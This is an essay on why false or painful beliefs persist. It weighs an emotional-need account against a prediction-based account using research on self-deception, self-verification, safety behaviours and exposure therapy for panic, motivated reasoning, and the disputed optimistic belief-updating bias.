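Some false beliefs are uncomfortable from the start. A woman with a dog phobia thinks almost any dog will bite her. Frances, a capable accountant, still thinks she is worthless after fifteen years of good appraisals. A husband notices that his faithful wife has a new perfume and keeps her phone face down, and he is certain she is having an affair.

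These cases are harder for the need account to explain than that of the mother in Yudkowsky's example, who believes her child has cancer. She has good evidence for her belief, whereas these three people are wrong and would be happier if they learned the truth.

The philosopher Alfred Mele calls self-deception "twisted" when people believe something they want to be false. His example is an insecure, jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, even though he doesn't want it to be true. In "straight" self-deception, people believe something they want to be true, such as that their children aren't using illegal drugs.

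On the traditional view, people who deceive themselves know the truth and hide it from themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains that this seems paradoxical because they would have to believe two contradictory things at once, and carry out a plan to fool themselves without seeing through it. Mele's conditions are easier to meet. On his account, people deceive themselves if a motive biases how they treat their evidence, the bias leads them to a false belief, and their evidence favours the opposite.

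Some philosophers think emotion explains why a man who wants a faithful wife would be biased towards thinking she is unfaithful. In their view, Othello wants Desdemona to be faithful so badly that he becomes anxious, and his anxiety makes innocent things, such as a missing handkerchief, look suspicious. If this is right, his desire helps to cause his belief, but the belief doesn't help to satisfy it, so the case doesn't support the view that false beliefs persist because they meet emotional needs.

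The prediction account has less trouble with painful beliefs, since it doesn't imply that beliefs should be pleasant. The woman with the phobia crosses the road whenever she sees a dog, so she learns as little about dogs as Ruth learned about Derek by taking the stairs. Frances attributes her appraisals to her manager's kindness. The husband is harder to explain, because he checks his wife's phone every night and finds nothing. But he may reason that a careful adulterer would delete her messages, in which case finding nothing is only weak evidence that she is faithful.

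### Pain that prevents a worse pain

A defender of the need account can say that a painful belief spares the person something worse. For example, a husband who expects betrayal can't be surprised by it, and Frances can't be turned down for partner at her firm because she never applies.

This explanation could be true, and removing the worse pain would test it. Suppose Frances's firm starts promoting everyone to partner after sixteen years, whatever their record. The promotion wouldn't be evidence of her ability, but nobody could turn her down any more. If fear of rejection was sustaining her low opinion of herself, that opinion should begin to soften. If it stayed just as firm for years, the explanation would probably be wrong.

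Coherence therapy, a form of psychotherapy, extends this idea to a wide range of problems. Its practitioners' website, *Coherence Therapy*, describes most symptoms as "compellingly necessary" given what a person has learned emotionally, often without being aware of it. The therapist Bruce Ecker lists panic attacks, low self-worth, procrastination and fidgeting among these symptoms in *Erasing Problematic Emotional Learnings*.

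*Changes That Last, Changes That Don't* (Ecker, 2007) describes a client who had given up on becoming a talk-show host. Speaking as if to a person whose sudden rages had been terrifying, the client said, "I'd rather cut short my possibilities" than face that rage. On Ecker's model, the client holds back because an underlying belief makes it necessary, and would stop holding back if the belief went away.

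The need account fits the client's symptom but not the belief underlying it. Holding back protects the client from rage, but the belief that success will bring rage doesn't protect the client from anything. The client presumably learned it from real outbursts. To remove such a belief, a coherence therapist has the client bring it vividly to mind together with an experience that contradicts it. Ecker bases this on research into memory reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory can leave it open to change for a while.

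The theory predicts that more good appraisals won't help Frances if she thinks she is worthless because success once made somebody furious. She should improve once she discovers that her success no longer makes anyone angry, even if nobody argues with her about her ability. If she came to expect no anger and still thought she was worthless, that would count against the theory. To test this, the therapist would need to write down the suspected belief before treatment and measure it separately from the symptom.

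Nobody seems to have run such a test on a large scale. According to the web page *Is coherence therapy evidence-based?*, the therapy lacks randomised trials against other treatments, large outcome studies, replication by outsiders, and studies of which of its parts matter. Its companion page, *Coherence therapy criticism*, notes that the evidence consists mainly of case studies, which can't rule out placebo effects, the influence of a good therapist or natural improvement. As with Leverage's charts, the therapy's questions may also prompt the client to supply a reason, whether or not it is correct. Even if memories can change as Ecker describes, that wouldn't show that most symptoms are necessary.

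### The costlier mistake

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000. It starts from the fact that one mistake can do much more harm than the opposite mistake, as with McKay and Dennett's smoke detector. The defender can apply this to the woman with the phobia. If she wrongly thinks a dog is dangerous, she takes a short detour, but if she wrongly thinks it is safe, she could be bitten.

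Suppose that crossing the road costs her 1 unit and a bite costs 50. If p is the chance that the dog will bite her unless she crosses, she should cross when

p × 50 > 1

that is, when the chance is above 2 per cent. But the formula tells her what to do and not what to believe. She could put the chance at 5 per cent and cross the road, as plenty of cautious people do. In fact she puts it at 60 per cent. The extra 55 points don't make her any safer, and they make every walk frightening.

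A defender of the view that false beliefs meet emotional needs might reply that few people would cross the road to avoid a 5 per cent risk unless they were really afraid. Natural selection could therefore have favoured exaggerated beliefs about danger. That is plausible for dogs and snakes, but even if such beliefs helped our ancestors, it doesn't follow that they meet a need people have now.

The theory supports the need account only if her belief depends on which mistake she herself dreads. Padded sleeves would test this, because they make a bite painless without making the dog less likely to bite. If her belief does depend on that dread, her estimate of the chance of a bite should fall when she puts them on. If it stays at 60 per cent, the prospect of a painful bite isn't what keeps her estimate high.

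Error management theory is harder to apply to the husband. Being deceived would humiliate him, but accusing a faithful wife could end his marriage. If he fears losing her more than being humiliated, the theory predicts that he will trust her. Because the theory could otherwise explain both trust and suspicion, researchers would have to ask jealous people which mistake they feared more before asking what they believed.

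### Keeping the self predictable

The psychologist William Swann offers a different explanation for people like Frances. According to his self-verification theory, people form views of themselves from how others treat them, and gradually become surer of them. A settled self-view helps people predict how others will behave and feel that things are as they should be, so they look for feedback that confirms it, even if it is unflattering.

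According to the rival theory, self-enhancement, everyone wants praise. Babies seem to like approval. They prefer voices with an approving melody at four and a half months and look longer at smiling faces at five months, as Ashokkumar (2020) describes in *The Saboteur Within*. By the middle of childhood, children prefer feedback that confirms how they see themselves.

The same person can have both wishes. In *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989) found that people with low self-esteem, like everyone else, would rather hear about their strengths than their weaknesses. But when the feedback concerned a weakness, they sought unfavourable comments. Frances might be glad to talk about her singing, which she thinks is good, and still go to her harshest colleague for an opinion of her work.

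Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, combined the studies that allowed a fair comparison of self-enhancement and self-verification theories. They measured self-enhancement by how much participants in general favoured positive feedback, and self-verification by how much stronger this preference was in people who thought well of themselves than in people who didn't. Both measures are correlations.

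| What researchers measured | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements about feedback, such as its accuracy | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings about feedback | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Which feedback or evaluator people sought | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Quality of relationships, high risk of rejection | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Quality of relationships, low risk of rejection | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

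Subtracting the self-verification figure from the self-enhancement figure gives a rough idea of whether people with low opinions of themselves preferred praise or criticism. The difference is 0.16 for feelings, so praise still made them feel better, and −0.03 for seeking feedback, so they had almost no preference. They leaned towards unflattering feedback when they had to choose what to read (0.18 for self-enhancement against 0.32 for self-verification), but towards praise when they only rated how much they would like to read it (0.41 against 0.27). So the preference for criticism exists but is much weaker than the phrase "prefer unflattering feedback" suggests.

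The self-verification effect reversed, to −0.62, in one experiment whose 50 participants thought that a critical evaluator was likely to reject them. Kwang and Swann conclude that people give up confirmation of their self-views when it threatens a relationship. On this basis, they divided the studies of couples into high and low risk of rejection, and put dating couples and judgements of a partner's overall worth in the high-risk group. The division is reasonable, but Swann had a theory to defend, and other researchers might have drawn the line elsewhere.

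A defender of the need account can say that Frances needs a stable picture of herself, and that her low opinion provides one. The prediction account can explain much of the same evidence without this need. Suppose her credence that she is bad at her job is 0.8, and she meets an assessor who she thinks is equally likely to be careful (right 90% of the time) or careless (right half the time). Given her credence, a careful assessor would call her good with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and a careless one with a probability of 0.5. If the assessor calls her good, her credence that he is careful should therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.26 / 0.76, or about 0.34. If he calls her bad, it should rise to 0.74 / 1.24, or about 0.60.

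Given what she believes, Frances has good reason to trust the critic more and, if she wants useful advice, to go back to him. This could account for the judgements in the top row of the table. Kwang and Swann themselves say that people value unflattering feedback because it seems accurate, although it is unpleasant. Whatever her reason for choosing him, her choice will keep her belief going, since she will hear mostly from people who share it.

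Researchers could test the two explanations by offering Frances two assessments, one favorable and one critical, that she knows a computer wrote at random. If she wants information, she has no reason to prefer either, but if she wants confirmation, she might still choose the critical one. If her preference for criticism disappeared, that would count against the reply that her belief keeps her predictable to herself.

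Measuring discomfort might also help. In *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk argues that earlier studies relied too much on what people said they felt, and looks for self-verification in blood pressure and behaviour. If praise makes Frances tense without her noticing, her tension would fit the need account better than her report that she enjoys praise. But an unexpected compliment could also raise her pulse because it surprised her, even if she had no wish to stay the same.

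### Panic and the relief of sitting down

Panic disorder is a good place to compare the two accounts because the feared event is specific and keeps failing to happen. Malcolm has had about 200 panic attacks and thinks that one of them will give him a heart attack. A typical attack goes like this:

1. His heart speeds up in a supermarket queue.
2. He takes this for the start of a heart attack, which frightens him and makes his heart beat faster.
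3. He sits down on the floor and breathes slowly.
4. The attack passes and he feels enormous relief.
5. He concludes that he sat down just in time.

The clinical psychologist Paul Salkovskis argued in 1991 that step 3 keeps the fear going. He called such precautions safety-seeking behaviours, now usually "safety behaviours". They include leaving the shop, never entering it, and small actions a bystander wouldn't notice. The precautions tend to suit the fear, so someone who expects to faint might lean on the trolley. In *Cognition-behaviour links in the persistence of panic*, Salkovskis, Clark and Gelder found the pattern of links they had predicted between catastrophic thoughts and safety behaviours in 147 patients.

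Malcolm can't learn whether panic is deadly from surviving 200 attacks if he sat down every time. He would have survived if panic was harmless, but also if it was deadly and sitting down prevented the heart attack. Suppose he is 80 per cent confident that panic is deadly, and thinks a deadly panic would kill him 30 per cent of the time if he stayed standing. Each attack he survived standing up would then multiply the odds that panic is deadly by 0.7. His confidence should fall to about 40 per cent after five such attacks and about 10 per cent after ten.

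On the need account, the relief he feels when he sits down rewards him for doing so, so he does it again. On the prediction account, sitting down keeps him from seeing evidence against his belief. On both accounts, his belief should last, and both can be right. But the relief comes from sitting down, and he needs it because he believes he is about to die. So the need account explains his habit better than it explains his belief, unless the belief also does something for him, such as sparing him a return to a job he hates.

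The accounts differ on what should happen once he gets the evidence. On the prediction account, having enough attacks while standing up should change his mind, provided he trusts what he sees, even if nobody does anything about his job. If he needs the belief, he should resist the evidence until someone deals with the need the fear was meeting. He might decide that he has been lucky, or come home convinced that the next attack will cause a stroke.

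### Exposure with and without safety behaviours

In exposure therapy, patients repeatedly face what they fear. If safety behaviours hide the evidence, exposure should work better without them. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (Hilleke, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Salkovskis and colleagues in which patients who used safety behaviours had smaller reductions in catastrophic beliefs and anxiety. But this result doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, because a patient who stops sitting down loses the relief and gains the evidence at the same time.

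Experiments with healthy students show more clearly how a precaution can mislead. *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* describes an experiment in which researchers gave some of 68 students a way to protect themselves from a harmless signal. These students continued to think the signal was dangerous, while the others grew less worried. When the researchers added data from two earlier studies, they found that about a quarter of those who took the precaution became more convinced of the danger, but hardly anyone in the comparison groups did.

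Missing evidence can explain why a belief persists, but not why it gets stronger. *Behavior as information* (Gangemi, 2012) examines a possible reason, that people treat their own caution, such as avoiding something, as evidence of danger. This is a mistake about evidence, and people can make it without benefiting from it.

A precaution that gives relief but leaves the evidence in view would better separate the accounts. Milosevic and Radomsky (2013), in *Keep Your Eye on the Target*, came close to testing one. They had 126 people who were very afraid of spiders test a specific negative belief with a live tarantula, and randomly assigned some of them to use safety gear. If relief protected the belief, the gear should have kept it strong, but the people with the gear had weaker negative beliefs about spiders afterward than the people without it. Someone wearing thick gloves can still find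 out whether a tarantula jumps at people, and the gloves may even let them get close enough to see.

That may be why the wider evidence is mixed. In *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) conclude from their review that safety behaviours tend to interfere with exposure, and they advise therapists to phase them out. Hilleke and colleagues found no link between safety behaviours and how much fear 268 panic patients expected or felt, but they recorded only whether patients used any, so sitting down to prevent a heart attack would have counted the same as humming to pass the time.

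### Exposure that sets out to prove the patient wrong

For a long time therapists thought that patients should stay in a frightening situation until their fear died down. In 2014 Michelle Craske and colleagues recommended testing the patient's prediction instead. Malcolm would say how likely he thought a heart attack was, do whatever he thought most likely to cause one, and compare the result with his prediction. They thought that the bigger the surprise, the more he would learn.

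In *Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders*, Pittig, Heinig and colleagues (2023) examined 8,484 records of such exercises. Before each one, patients named the event they feared and rated its probability. Afterwards they rated to what extent it had happened and how likely it would be next time. The researchers then estimated each patient's learning rate, the share of the prediction error that the patient corrected for. The average was 0.65. If Malcolm puts the chance of a heart attack at 60 per cent and doesn't have one, that rate brings his estimate down to 21 per cent. A quarter of the patients had rates below 0.5, which would leave his estimate above 30 per cent.

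Among the 605 patients with outcome data, the size of the surprise did not predict who got better. Patients who changed their expectations more did improve more, and the learning rate was the best predictor (β = 0.36). So seeing a prediction fail isn't enough unless patients also revise it. This is compatible with the need account, because a patient who needs a belief might be slow to give it up. But slow learners may just have very firm expectations, or think they survived by luck. Pittig and colleagues didn't measure what purpose the beliefs served for patients. Patients who were recovering for some other reason might also have found it easier to revise their expectations.

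Hilleke and colleagues found that panic patients kept overestimating how frightened they would be, which seems to conflict with the idea that the brain learns from its errors. Before their first bus ride, the patients expected an average fear of 7.7 out of 10 and felt 5.8. Over repeated exercises, both expected and felt fear fell by more than a point, but the gap between them hardly changed.

A slow learner would do the same, however, if the fear was falling. Suppose felt fear drops by 0.3 points on each trip and the patient corrects a fifth of the error each time. The gap between predicted and felt fear will settle at 0.3 / 0.2, or 1.5 points, close to the study's average of 1.47. Error management offers another explanation, since unexpected terror is worse than preparing for fear that never comes. Testing patients whose fear had stopped falling would distinguish the two explanations, because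 a slow learner's predictions would eventually become accurate.

Trials that vary the treatment itself give Craske's approach some support. Simply Psychology's *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment* describes one by Treanor and colleagues (2025), with 89 adults who had social anxiety or panic disorder. Some stayed in each situation until their fear halved or 45 minutes had passed, while others tested a prediction. The two treatments did equally well on the main measures, but secondary results favoured testing predictions. Right after treatment, 43 per cent of the patients who did this had a clinically significant drop in self-reported anxiety, against 13 per cent of the others. They had also spent less time on exposure, 11 minutes per session compared with 28. The patients who waited for their fear to fall also saw that no disaster happened, which may be why they did nearly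 as well.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach* (Nadel, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in response rates between the two approaches among 1,328 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In *Instructed increase in fear activation during exposure exercises*, Richter, Hamm and colleagues had some of 124 panic patients bring on extra symptoms, for instance by breathing too fast, while they faced the situations they feared. This should have been a more convincing test, since surviving with a pounding heart is stronger evidence of safety than surviving with a calm one. But these patients did worse than the others on two of four measures straight after treatment and no better four months later. An earlier trial, *Maximizing the efficacy of interoceptive exposure by optimizing inhibitory learning*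 (2013), had favoured an intensive version of such exercises, but as Pittig and colleagues point out, the people who got it also got more exposure.

These trials show that people can lose frightening beliefs without anyone identifying a need behind them. They don't show that needs never matter, because none of them gave two groups the same evidence and addressed the need in only one. Malcolm's wife, for example, comes home early on the days he panics. A trial could give two groups of patients like him the same exercises, but have partners in one group come home early on fixed days, whether or not the patient had panicked. If the need account is right about Malcolm, he should be less likely in that group to start worrying about his heart again after therapy ends.

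## Why a biased pattern does not by itself show a motive

People often accept welcome evidence quickly and find fault with unwelcome evidence. Motivated reasoning and prior beliefs could each produce this pattern, which creates an identification problem. Evidence that people dislike usually also conflicts with what they already believe, and they may have had reasons to distrust it long before they cared about the answer.

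Suppose Nina and Omar read that a dealer has vouched for a newly discovered painting. Neither owns it or stands to gain from the answer, and both start with a credence of 0.5 that it is genuine. Nina thinks the dealer is honest but fallible, and vouches for 80 per cent of genuine paintings and 20 per cent of fakes. Omar once heard that the dealer takes money to talk up doubtful pictures and seldom bothers with good ones, which sell themselves. He thinks the dealer vouches for 30 per cent of genuine paintings and 60 per cent of fakes. Their new credences are

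- Nina: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80
- Omar: (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.33

They agreed before they read the report and now disagree sharply, although both followed Bayes' rule and neither wanted a particular answer. If Omar had bet that the painting was a fake, an onlooker would probably have called his response wishful thinking. You can't tell from a credence alone what produced it, as with Helen and Joan, who reached the same credence although comfort influenced only one of them.

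Asking Omar why he distrusts the dealer would be of limited help. He may have heard the story years ago, or he may have gone looking for it after he placed the bet.

### From exam results to politics

Social psychologists met this problem when studying how people explain success and failure. Students who pass an exam tend to credit their ability, while those who fail tend to blame the exam. In 1975 Dale Miller and Michael Ross questioned whether this showed a need to protect self-esteem. They argued that people usually intend and expect to succeed, so success seems to result from what they did, while failure surprises them and makes them look for another cause. A student who passed her first nine exams has some reason to suspect the exam when she fails the tenth.

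Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued in 1982 that the experiments of the time could not show whether motives or ordinary thought processes caused the bias, because both kinds of theory could be made to fit almost any result. Suppose people take less credit for a success when an expert is going to check their explanation. One psychologist can say that they want to avoid embarrassment, and another that expecting a check makes them think of more causes. If they took more credit instead, the first could say that they wanted to impress the expert, and the second that being watched drew their attention to themselves.

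Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a similar objection to research on political reasoning in 2020. In a common design, researchers show people a study and randomise whether its result favours the left or the right. People tend to rate the study more highly if the result suits their side. But the researchers don't randomise what people want. A Republican is likely to find a result that favours Democrats surprising as well as unwelcome, and either could explain a low rating. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* extends the argument to research on biased belief more generally. It argues that clear violations of Bayes' rule are rare, and that most of the other evidence comes from designs whose results don't obviously conflict with the rule.

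Forecasts raise the same problem. Supporters of a candidate usually expect her to win, but Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, point out that what voters know about her may explain both their support and their forecast. Learning that she is thoughtful, for example, gives a voter reason to like her and to expect her to do well. Some voters may also come to prefer whoever they think will win. To rule out the possibility that voters' knowledge explains both, a researcher would have to account for what each voter had learned about the candidate, not just how much.

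Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, warn against assuming a motive without showing that it made a difference, and against ignoring motives because a purely cognitive explanation is available. They add that researchers often can't say what an unbiased answer would have been. If one group rates a study's methods 3 out of 7 and another rates them 5, either or both groups could be biased, since nobody knows the correct rating.

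### Attempts to separate wishes from expectations

Some researchers think they can still show that a motive is at work. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024) in which participants said whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of a made-up study of the policy. Only some of them knew the study's result, and the ratings from those who didn't know it served as a baseline. Both prior beliefs and desires contributed to biased judgements.

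This is better than measuring only which party people support. But someone may support a policy because they think it works, or think it works because they support it, and asking about each separately can't show which came first.

Another reply is that distrust of opposing evidence doesn't explain why people accept weak evidence for their own side. Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, accepts that it can be reasonable to scrutinise a report that contradicts a large body of earlier evidence. But in four studies, people also treated anecdotes and a single non-expert's opinion as evidence when these supported a conclusion they liked. A strong prior gives people a reason to doubt a good study on the other side, but it is less clear why it would make them count a stranger's anecdote as evidence.

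A defender of the prediction account can reply that people may think a stranger who says something plausible is probably well informed, just as Frances had reason to trust an assessor who agreed with her when she thought she was bad at her job. Jettinghoff's later studies are harder to explain this way. People who approved of letting social and emotional goals influence their beliefs showed a self-serving bias, while people who disapproved did not. If priors alone caused the bias, it is unclear why approval should matter. However, the two groups may have differed in other ways, since approval was not randomly assigned.

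Researchers can also make sure that everyone knows how reliable the evidence is. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues repeatedly measured 656 undergraduates' beliefs about how well they had done on an IQ test compared with others. The students received feedback that was sometimes wrong, but they knew how reliable it was. They gave roughly the right weight to their priors but gave positive feedback more weight than negative. Distrust like Omar's can't easily explain this. But presumably nearly all the students wanted to do well, so the experiment had no group with the opposite wish. People who simply learn more from high scores than from low ones would also have produced the same result.

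Defenders of the need account can also reply to this whole line of argument that people's priors depend partly on whom they chose to trust in the past. Hutmacher and colleagues cite this as a reason not to treat a person's existing beliefs as a neutral starting point. If Omar had spent years reading only the dealer's enemies because he enjoyed it, his distrust would still be motivated even though his update followed Bayes' rule. That may well happen, but to show it, researchers would have to study how people came to distrust a source as well as how they react to its latest report.

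### Good news and bad news about risk

Psychologists have argued for more than a decade over one experiment in which the problem takes a mathematical form. In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan reported that people revise their estimates of personal risk more after good news than after bad. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, describe the task:

1. A participant estimates her chance of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or lung cancer.
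2. After each estimate, she sees how common the event is in people like her.
3. She later estimates her own chances again.
4. The researchers count the information as good news if the event is less common than her first estimate of her own risk, and as bad news if it is more common.

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the pattern of people revising their beliefs more after good news than after bad was a statistical artefact, which people with no bias at all could produce. If the pattern arose because people wanted to be safe, it would help to explain how they stay optimistic despite plenty of statistics.

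An older method of measuring optimism shows how this can happen. Researchers ask people to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher), and treat a negative average as a sign of optimism. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, imagine that everyone knows their own future. About 6 per cent of people in the UK will get lung cancer, and they all answer +3. The other 94 per cent cautiously answer −1. The average is

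0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

so the population looks optimistic although everyone is right. To balance the others, the people who will get cancer would have to give an answer nearly 16 times as far from zero, and the scale stops at 3. When Harris and colleagues controlled for artefacts of this kind in five studies, they found no optimism left over.

### How unbiased people could seem to ignore bad news

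Sharot and her colleagues' task has no such scale, but it compares each person's own risk with the average. Garrett and Sharot give the critics' example of someone who puts her own chance of being robbed at 10 per cent and the average person's at 40 per cent. She then learns that the average is 30 per cent. This is good news, because robbery is less common than she thought. But it counts as bad news under the original scoring, because 30 per cent is higher than her estimate of her own risk.

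To see what she should do, it helps to use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, set out the Bayesian standard that the critics use:

ratio = own odds / supposed average odds

new own odds = ratio × true average odds

Her own odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, and the odds she gave the average person are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, so her odds are one sixth of the average. The true average odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, so her new odds should be one sixth of that, or 0.07, which is a chance of 6.7 per cent. If she lowers her estimate from 10 to 6.7 per cent, she has updated correctly, but the original scoring counts this as moving 3.3 points the wrong way after bad news.

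Mistakes like this would matter less if they were equally common in both directions. But Hahn and Harris (2014) point out that when an event is uncommon, most people have information that correctly suggests they are at less risk than average. Suppose that 30 per cent of people will get a disease, and that half of them have a family history of it, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Then 22 per cent of the population have a family history, and their risk is 68 per cent. The remaining 78 per cent have a risk of 19 per cent. The average risk is still 30 per cent, but nearly four in five people are right to think they are safer than average.

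The arithmetic can also favour good news when researchers classify the news correctly. Everyone in the table learns that the average risk is 30 per cent and follows the Bayesian standard exactly. People in the middle column had thought the average was 40 per cent, so the news is good, while those in the last column had thought it was 20 per cent, so the news is bad.

| Own odds compared with average | Own risk after good news | Own risk after bad news |
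|---|---|---|
| Half | 25.0% → 17.6% (7.4 points) | 11.1% → 17.6% (6.5 points) |
| The same | 40.0% → 30.0% (10.0 points) | 20.0% → 30.0% (10.0 points) |
| Double | 57.1% → 46.2% (11.0 points) | 33.3% → 46.2% (12.8 points) |

If most people belong in the top row, they will seem to learn slightly more from good news even if they have no wish to be safe. Under the original scoring, the person who goes from 25.0 to 17.6 per cent also counts as having heard bad news, because 30 is more than 25, and her 7.4-point drop counts as a failure to learn from it.

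Shah and colleagues ran simulations of this kind, and the simulated rational agents changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, according to Birkbeck's *Study casts doubt on claim that people are over-optimistic*. They found no optimistic updating when they applied several analyses to five experiments with people. They also said that every available analysis had important weaknesses and that no robust test yet existed.

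### Garrett and Sharot's reply

Garrett and Sharot (2017) accepted that the original scoring could misclassify trials but thought it rarely did. Two earlier studies had asked people to estimate the average risk as well as their own, and the asymmetry remained when the researchers used those estimates to decide what counted as good news. But in their own later study of neutral events, the two ways of scoring disagreed on 25 per cent of trials.

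Garrett and Sharot also objected that 93 per cent of the agents in one of the critics' simulations had ratios below 1. In the data they re-examined from 32 people, the average ratio was 1.12, which was not significantly different from 1, the ratio at which the artefact disappears. But an average near 1 doesn't show that most people's ratios are near 1. In the example of the inherited disease, 78 per cent of people have a ratio of 0.56 and the other 22 per cent have a ratio of 5, so the average is 1.53 even though most people's ratio is well below 1.

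A direct comparison with the Bayesian standard avoids this problem because it uses each person's ratio for each event. Garrett and Sharot found that people were further from the standard after bad news than after good. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, found the same in 27 people. Their participants moved 1.08 points further after good news than after bad, whereas Bayesian agents with the same estimates would have moved 0.93 points less after good news. This is the best evidence for Sharot's view, because here the artefact should have made people look pessimistic.

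The Bayesian standard assumes that a person's risk relative to the average stays the same when she learns the true average. A woman in a village may think that 20 per cent of people get burgled and that her own risk is 11 per cent. If she learns that the average is 30 per cent, she should raise her own estimate to about 18 per cent under this standard. But she may reasonably suppose that the burglaries she hadn't known about happen in cities, and stay close to 11. She would then seem to resist bad news, although she was only using what she knew about where she lived.

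The two sides agree about another artefact. Suppose an event has a true frequency of 30 per cent, and people's first guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Guesses above 30 are on average 35 points too high, and guesses below 30 are on average 15 points too low. If everyone corrects half their error, people who guessed too high will move an average of 17.5 points and people who guessed too low will move an average of 7.5. People will therefore seem to prefer good news when the event is unpleasant but bad news when it is pleasant, the reversal that Shah and colleagues reported.

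Shah and colleagues took the reversal as a sign that the method was at fault, while Garrett and Sharot blamed the choice of events. Garrett and Sharot then tested 142 people on everyday events whose frequencies centred on 50 per cent, which removed the uneven room for correction. For unpleasant events, people changed their estimates by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the changes were 8.7 and 7.8 points. But the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought the average was, so the study could not show how many trials the scoring had misclassified.

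### Events nobody cares about

If wishes cause the asymmetry, it should disappear for events that people don't care about either way, such as whether the next passing car will be black (Medical Xpress, 2021). *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three preregistered studies with 300 people in total. People still changed their estimates more when an event turned out to be less likely than they had thought, although the results varied between samples and methods of analysis. Burton said that optimism might still exist but the current methods return false positives.

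Garrett and Sharot (2023) replied that the events in these studies had an average frequency close to 30 per cent on a scale from 0 to 100, which creates the uneven room for correction they had warned about. In the original task, frequencies ran from 10 to 70 per cent and people could answer only between 3 and 77. They also reanalysed the data, adding a fourth experiment that Burton and colleagues had left out of the pooled results. Three of the four supplementary analyses then narrowly lost statistical significance (p = 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07), while the fourth remained significant.

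They then ran their own study with 100 people and events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The main analysis found no asymmetry (p = 0.74), and neither did the method researchers usually use for this task. Three other methods did find an asymmetry. Two found it in the opposite direction from Burton and colleagues' result, and one, by Garrett and Sharot's account, found it in the same direction.

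So there is no consistent bias for neutral events once the scale is balanced, which supports Sharot's position. But the choice of analysis could still change the result, as Burton and colleagues had complained. The researchers also had a position to defend and did not preregister the study. *Optimism where there is none*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists the study as the only attempt to replicate Burton and colleagues' work and records the replication as failed.

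Hutmacher and colleagues reviewed the dispute in 2025 and left it unsettled. That year, the first study in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* found no significant difference in how people weighed good and bad news. Of its participants, 43 per cent gave more weight to good news and 48 per cent to bad.

A related artefact appears in experiments on learning from rewards, where people choose repeatedly between two options and seem to learn more from pleasant surprises than from unpleasant ones. Godara (2025) shows in *Bias or Optimality* that fitting the standard model produces this bias even for agents that follow Bayes' rule. These agents learn less from each new result as their evidence accumulates, and the decline is the same for good and bad results. The standard model uses a fixed learning rate for each kind of result, so the slowdown appears as a bias toward good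 results.

By 2026, it was clear that some versions of the method can make unbiased people look optimistic, but not that this artefact explains every result. Better scoring alone would not show a motive, because these experiments did not assign what participants wished for. Nearly everyone would rather not have cancer, and cancer differs from laundry detergent in how common it is and how much people know about their own chances, as well as in how they feel about it.

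### What a decisive test would need

An experiment with the dealer and the painting could separate the explanations. The researchers would first need to randomize which answer each participant hopes is true. They could do this by tossing a coin in front of each participant. After heads, the participant would win £50 if the painting is genuine, and after tails, if it is a fake. With enough participants, the two groups should be similar in how much they know about art and how far they trust dealers. Participants should see the toss because otherwise they might take the prize as a hint about the painting.

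Everyone also has to get the same evidence and take it in. If people who hope for a fake stop reading halfway through the dealer's report, their wish has affected what they know, but the experiment can't show whether the wish also affects how they weigh what they have read.

Finally, the researchers have to measure people's priors before the coin toss, or fix them. To fix them, they could choose the painting at random from a batch in which half are genuine, and tell everyone that the dealer vouches for 80 per cent of genuine paintings and 20 per cent of fakes. Everyone who accepts this should reach a probability of 0.80, whichever way the coin landed. If people who want the painting to be genuine average 0.86 and the others average 0.73, Omar's kind of distrust can't explain the gap, because both groups should contain equal numbers of people like him.

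Participants must also have no influence over the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl note that people with some control over what happens can reasonably expect to help bring about the outcome they want, so a runner's confidence before a race is not clear evidence of wishful thinking.

However, a £50 prize may be the wrong kind of stake. Thaler (2020) reports experiments with over 1,500 people in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, and notes that theories disagree about whether good news is enough to make people too optimistic or whether something like self-image has to be involved. Researchers can't randomly assign people a desire to be clever, but they could give everyone the same puzzle, tell a random half that it measures intelligence and the rest that it measures nothing in particular, and then give both groups feedback of the same known reliability.

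## Experiments that change what people want and hold the evidence fixed

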